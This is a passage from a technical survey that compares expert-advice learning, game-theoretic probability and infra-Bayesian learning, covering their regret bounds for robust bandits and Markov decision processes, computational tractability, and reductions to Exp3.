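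However, the constants are large. For ten dimensions, one equation and s = R = 1, the bound is smaller than the trivial bound T only after about a billion rounds.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. In a robust one, they determine only a credal set, from which nature chooses. Appel and Kosoy treat an entire episode of H steps as one round of the market. The "action" is then a policy for the whole episode, and the "observation" is everything that happens in it. For S states, A actions and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of

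H × √(S³AT), up to logarithms,

whereas Tian and colleagues had a bound of order H² × (SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The class of all robust processes is too large for the market to learn directly. Appel and Kosoy replace each process with a much vaguer model, which recommends one action for each state and step. The vague model assigns a value to each possible next state and sets a lower limit on the expected sum of the reward and the next state's value if the learner takes the recommended action. It doesn't constrain the outcomes of other actions. If the original process is a true model, one can choose a vague model that is also true, and low regret under it implies low regret under the original. The learner therefore doesn't need to learn the consequences of actions it has no reason to take.

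The two bounds assume different limits on rewards. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so up to H per episode. Appel and Kosoy assume that nature has some permitted way of behaving under which the expected remaining reward never exceeds 1, whatever the learner does. This difference accounts for one factor of H in the older bound. Without that factor, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 40 million episodes with ten states and four actions.

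The comparators also differ. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* notes that Appel and Kosoy's result is for turn-based games, in which the opponent sees the learner's current action before responding. Suppose both players name heads or tails, and the learner earns 1 if they match. The learner can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin if they choose simultaneously, but can guarantee nothing if the opponent chooses second. A learner who earns nothing over T rounds therefore has zero regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure, but T/2 by that of Tian and colleagues. The improvement from T^(2/3) to √T thus did not carry over to simultaneous moves.

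In November 2026, Liu and colleagues closed that gap by weighing many complete guesses about future losses. For simultaneous moves and losses of up to 1 per step, they prove a regret bound of H^(3/2) × S × √(AT), up to logarithms, against the stricter comparator that limits the opponent to moves it actually made. After adjusting for the scale of rewards, this bound is lower than Appel and Kosoy's by a factor of √(HS). They also show that the earlier algorithm with separate learners in each state can't achieve this rate if its rule for restarting those learners is fixed in advance. Frequent restarts reduce the lag in the estimates but erase the data needed to tell similar actions apart, and with the best compromise, regret grows as T^(2/3).

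### Can a computer run it?

None of these general algorithms is practical. Appel and Kosoy say that they do not address computational efficiency. To cover a ten-dimensional class of linear hypotheses to within r = 0.01, their bound allows for about 10⁵⁹ fattened models, even with s = R = 1. This number hardly affects the regret, which depends on it only through its logarithm, about 136, but a computer running their market would have to keep an account for every bettor.

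*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent for problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. The agent stores only the corner points of its sets and chooses the action with the best worst case. In a test where nature's behaviour was partly unspecified, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. It also chose well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave behind a visible thousand dollars. The experiments cover only small problems, and the paper gives no new regret bound.

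*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a linear case in which a learner can have regret of order √T, up to logarithms, and run in polynomial time. Each arm is a point in a ball, and so is each outcome. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The learner, which uses no market, keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes seen so far. It gives every other combination an unfamiliarity score, which is 1 on the ellipsoid's surface and increases outside it.

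1. For each arm, the learner finds the outcome that minimizes the reward plus λ times the unfamiliarity. It plays the arm for which this minimum is highest.
2. It repeats the arm until the number of repetitions times the unfamiliarity of their average outcome reaches 1.
3. It enlarges the ellipsoid to take account of that average, and returns to step 1.

The penalty makes the learner optimistic, because a bad outcome counts for less if nothing like it has happened before. If the outcome happens, the learner soon stops and updates. Playing one arm for n rounds adds at most about λ + n/λ to the regret. Each update at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so there are about ln T updates, and the total regret is at most about λ ln T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T gives a rate of √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a rate of T^(2/3) mostly on their own, using a version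 that plays every arm for a fixed number of rounds. The AI model GPT-6 Astra then improved the rate to √T.

In step 1, the learner must find the arm whose worst outcome is best. Duality turns the minimum over outcomes into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization with a fixed number of quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so an efficient learner would also give efficient algorithms for many other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities of finitely many observations, instead of a ball. It also happens if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations involve products of the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome. In these cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for a learner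 who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. They leave open whether their method can give efficient learners for the wider class of problems that Appel and Kosoy's market covers.

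## Which guarantee is stronger when the theories face the same problem?

Low best-action regret is the stronger guarantee when there are few actions or few models. A learner who achieves it also has low maximin regret, and may earn far more than any model guarantees. With very many actions or long episodes, nature can make low best-action regret impossible while low maximin regret is still possible. Game-theoretic probability gives a guarantee about forecasts, which is comparable with the other two only after a further step turns the forecasts into actions.

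### From best-action regret to maximin regret

Suppose the learner has a list of N models, each of which gives a credal set for every action. For each model M, let a_M be an action with the highest guaranteed reward, and call that reward G(M). The learner runs Exp3, the bandit algorithm that needs only one loss per round, using only the actions a_M.

1. Let M be a true model. In every round, nature's distribution for a_M lies in M's credal set, so a_M has an expected reward of at least G(M).
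2. Over T rounds, the expected rewards of a_M therefore add up to at least T × G(M).
3. Exp3 runs on at most N actions, so the learner's expected total falls short of a_M's by at most √(2NT ln N).
4. The learner's maximin regret under M is therefore also at most √(2NT ln N).

For ten models and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 679. The learner uses the models only to draw up its list of actions and never tests them. If there are fewer actions than models, the learner can run Exp3 on all K actions without knowing the models, and the bound becomes √(2KT ln K).

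The argument also works when nature reacts to the learner. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, nature may use the entire past, and its response may depend on the current action in any way the credal sets allow. But the past fixes nature's distribution for each possible action before the learner draws one, which is all that Exp3's bound requires. Step 1 holds after every possible history, including the one that occurred, so the argument is not affected by the usual objection to best-action regret, that nature would have behaved differently if the learner had played a_M throughout.

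But the guarantee must hold in every round. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating earns either 0 or 3, depending on the learner's previous move, so no true model of single rounds can guarantee more than 0 from cooperating. The best guarantee is 1, from defecting. If the learner instead treats each block of ten rounds as one round, a true model can guarantee 27 per block from cooperating throughout, and Exp3 eventually earns nearly 2.7 per original round.

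*On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) gives the same argument for matrix games, where both players choose at the same time. It calls the shortfall from the game's value Nash regret, which is maximin regret for a learner who may randomize. Such a learner's best guarantee may come from a random mixture of actions. A mixture earns the average of what its actions earn, so it can't beat the best of them, and a learner who nearly matches the best action nearly matches the mixture too.

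Kosoy notes that this works well when the payoffs are unknown. An adversarial bandit algorithm has regret of order √(KT) however many actions the opponent has. An optimistic algorithm by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband estimates the whole payoff matrix, and its bound also grows with the square root of the number of opponent actions. If the opponent has 1,000 actions, this extra factor makes the bound more than 30 times higher.

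The reduction also covers some infinite sets of actions. Kosoy and Pathak apply it when the arms form a simplex, such as the ways to divide a budget among ten projects. In their linear setting, dividing the budget is never better than giving all of it to one project chosen at random with suitable probabilities. Exp3 therefore needs only ten arms, and it runs in polynomial time.

### Why the converse fails

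Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.4 from action A and 0.5 from action B, but the actual rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B in every round. Always playing B has zero maximin regret under this model and gives a total reward of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Exp3 with two actions has a best-action regret of at most 167, so its total reward is at least 8,833.

Appel and Kosoy reply that the learner must also match the most favourable true model in its class. If the class also contains the model "A pays at least 0.9", always playing B has a maximin regret of 4,000 under that model, so the learner has to find out that A is better.

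This helps when a model in the class describes the pattern of higher rewards. Suppose instead that A yields 1 in 8,000 rounds and 0.5 in the other 2,000, in an order that no model in the class describes. A still averages 0.9, but no true model in the class can guarantee more than 0.5 from A, because A yields only that much in some rounds. Low maximin regret then ensures a total of only about 5,000, while Exp3 still gets at least 8,833. Exp3 also matches the guarantee of any true model left out of the class, as long as one of Exp3's own actions achieves it.

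The last condition matters because a model can guarantee more than any fixed action earns. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on half of 10,000 days and 20 per cent on the other half, and these are the true chances. A learner who predicts whichever weather the forecaster thinks more likely is right on about 8,000 days. A learner who always predicts rain, or always predicts a dry day, is right on about 5,000. A learner with low best-action regret against these two constant predictions could therefore be right on about 3,000 fewer days than the model guarantees. The learner can fix this by adding "follow the forecaster" to its list of experts.

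*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, with several calibrated experts. Calibration limits how far the true probabilities can be from the forecasts but does not determine them, so the benchmark is the decision rule with the best worst case over the probabilities consistent with calibration. Its payoff can be lower than that of a Bayesian who knows the true probabilities, but the paper presents it as a more compelling benchmark than the best choice in hindsight. The paper also gives an algorithm whose average shortfall from this benchmark tends to zero.

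### Regret that comes from luck

Maiti and colleagues defend the weaker comparator with a game of rock-paper-scissors, in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game's value is 0. Suppose the opponent never plays rock, and plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Rock and scissors then each score 1/3 per round on average, the most any action can score. A learner who plays only these two gains about 3,333 over 10,000 rounds. But by chance, one of the two will do better than the other over those rounds, and playing it every time would have scored about 56 more than the learner on average.

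Best-action regret is thus positive even though the opponent gave up 3,333 to cause it. Nash regret is −3,333. As *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes, it can be negative because the opponent may play badly. Maiti and colleagues conclude that Nash regret better represents what two self-interested players care about. Their argument is persuasive for opponents who want to win, but less so when the opponent is nature, which has no reason to avoid moves that help the learner, such as a payoff of 0.9 on A.

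The weaker comparator also allows a faster rate. In another of their examples, the learner's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays up | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Learner plays down | 0 | 1 |

The learner can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 per round by playing up with probability 2/3. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, every strategy earns 1/2 per round on average, so expected Nash regret is zero. But after 10,000 rounds, the better of the two actions in hindsight would have earned about 30 more than the learner, and this difference grows as √T over T rounds. No learner can therefore guarantee best-action regret that grows more slowly than √T.

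Maiti and colleagues proved that Nash regret can grow as slowly as (ln T)² in any fixed matrix game if the learner sees the opponent's action and a noisy copy of the whole payoff matrix after each round. Exponential weights does not achieve this rate because it uses only the rewards its actions would have earned and ignores the structure of the game. If the learner sees only the opponent's action and the payoff for the pair of actions played, the proof covers only games with two actions per player.

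*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends this last result to games of any finite size. The difficulty is that the opponent can avoid some of its actions, so the learner knows some payoffs much less accurately than others. Zhang's algorithm assigns the highest possible value to every payoff it has seen too few times. It then plays close to the best strategy for the estimated game and adjusts after each opponent move. An opponent who exploits an error in the estimates has to favour some actions over others. The learner can see this and shift towards whatever does better against those actions, and the extra reward offsets the reward lost to the errors.

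The constant in Zhang's bound depends on the payoff matrix, and the bound requires the learner to see the opponent's actions. A learner that sees only its own reward cannot avoid regret of order √T, even when the game comes from a known finite list of two-by-two games. Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural for their purposes to assume that the learner sees the opponent's actions, because their opponent represents whatever the learner cannot model.

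### Where set-valued models gain

The bound from the reduction to Exp3 becomes useless when there are many models and each recommends a different action. Over 10,000 rounds, it exceeds the largest possible regret once there are about 750 models. With 100 models, it is 3,035, while the bound for E2D, the algorithm that acts on the market's forecasts, is about 1,300 if dec(ε) equals ε. Here dec(ε) measures how hard it is to earn reward while testing the models. For linear hypotheses, the bounds depend on the dimension of the class and not on the number of models, which may be infinite.

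Shared structure alone does not make credal sets necessary, because adversarial linear bandits keep best-action regret low even with infinitely many actions if the reward is linear in the action within each round. Credal sets help when the reward jumps between neighbouring actions. Suppose a city has a million possible traffic-light settings, and the best one guarantees a reward of 0.7 per round under the true model. Drivers respond so that every setting gives exactly its guaranteed reward, except one secret setting that gives 1. If nature chose the secret setting at random, the learner has at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it in 10,000 rounds, so its expected best-action regret is at least 2,970.

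The learner's maximin regret can still be small. If the guarantees depend on a few unknown quantities, such as the mean traffic on each road, the learner can estimate these from any settings it tries and work out which setting guarantees 0.7. According to Kosoy, adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms require the reward to depend on the arm in a regular way, whereas imprecise bandits require this only of the credal set. In exchange, the weaker assumption means "remaining content with a weaker notion of regret".

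The secret setting also shows the limits of Appel and Kosoy's reply. The model "this setting gives 1" is true, and a learner with low maximin regret under it would earn nearly 10,000. But a class with such a model for each of the million settings is too large to learn in 10,000 rounds. Enlarging the class raises the reward that the learner must match, until no learner can match it.

A theory that restricts nature can sometimes keep the stronger comparator. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the distributions available to a smoothed adversary, which cannot concentrate its questions too narrowly, form a credal set. The learner knows this set in advance and can still compete with the best hypothesis in hindsight. In a robust bandit, by contrast, the learner has to discover the credal sets as it plays.

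The other case is long episodes. In the combination lock with 20 steps, two states and two actions, best-action regret may grow linearly for about a million episodes. Appel and Kosoy's bound on maximin regret is H√(S³AT) for H steps, S states, A actions and T episodes. For this lock, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below T after 6,400 episodes.

Much of the improvement in this example comes from the lower standard, since the game's value is only what a learner earns without opening the lock. A learner can have zero maximin regret without ever opening it, even if the opponent would have let it succeed. The bound is more useful when some policy earns a good reward whatever the opponent does, because the learner must then do nearly as well as that policy.

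The number of models matters here too. If only five models are possible, the learner can treat the best policy for each as a single action and run Exp3 on the five policies. If the reward per episode is between 0 and 1, the learner's maximin regret over 10,000 episodes is at most 401, however long the episodes are.

### From forecasts to actions

Game-theoretic probability has no loss function, so its guarantee is not a regret bound. Given a loss function, a learner can turn the guarantee into one by choosing the act with the lowest expected loss under each defensive forecast. Vovk showed that this learner's regret over T rounds is of order √T against rules that vary smoothly with the data.

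The bound depends on how sharply the rival rule responds to the data. Suppose the learner must predict rain or a dry day from the air pressure, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and may randomize. One rival predicts a dry day with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the pressure rises. Under Vovk's bound, the learner makes at most 234 more expected mistakes than this rival over 10,000 days. If the rival's probability instead rises from 0 to 1 within the middle tenth of the scale, the bound is 587. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that switches abruptly at some pressure, because its slope there is infinite.

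This resembles the expert-advice guarantee, but the rivals form an infinite class and the learner does not keep a weight for each of them. In the simplest version of Vovk's result, the forecasting algorithm also does not use the loss function, so the same forecasts can serve every decision-maker whose losses change smoothly as they adjust their act to the forecast. Exponential weights needs a separate set of weights for each loss function. For decision-makers who switch abruptly between acts, Vovk has to adapt the forecasts to their losses.

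The step from forecasts to actions also requires the learner to see each outcome and know the loss that every action would have incurred. If the outcome depends on the action, Forecaster needs a separate forecast for each action, and bettors can settle only their bets on the action the learner took. A false forecast for an untried action could then go uncorrected indefinitely, so the learner would have to explore, as E2D does.

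### When the assumption is false

Exp3's guarantee holds even if every model is false. If the learner's only model guarantees a reward of 0.5 from B, but B actually yields 0.2 and A yields 0.4, Exp3 still averages nearly 0.4 per round. A learner that trusts the model and always plays B gets 0.2, and its maximin guarantee no longer applies. E2D may drop every model once the data contradict them all, but its rule for choosing actions then permits any choice. Adding a model that allows every outcome ensures that at least one model is true, but that model guarantees only a reward of zero.

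The table compares the three theories in their standard forms.

| | Prediction with expert advice | Game-theoretic probability | Infra-Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nature may do | Choose any losses within a fixed range, using the learner's past moves | Choose any outcome after seeing the forecast | Choose any distribution in the true model's credal sets, using the entire past |
| What the learner must be given | A list of experts or actions | A class of bettors whose bets vary continuously with the price | A class of models that contains a true one |
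| Comparator | The best expert or action on the outcomes that occurred | No bettor in the class gets rich; after the further step, the best smooth decision rule | The best reward that the most favourable true model guarantees |
| Typical rate over T rounds | √(T ln N) for N experts; √(KT) for K actions if the learner sees only its own loss | √T for forecasting errors, and for regret after the further step | √T times a factor for the dimension of the class; logarithmic for linear models if, for the action that a misleading model recommends, its credal set is always at least a fixed distance from the true one |
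| What happens if the assumption fails | The bound assumes no model of nature, but means little if every expert is poor or if nature would have reacted differently to another action | The bound assumes no model of nature, but the forecasts may miss patterns on which no bettor bets | The bound lapses if no model in the class is true |
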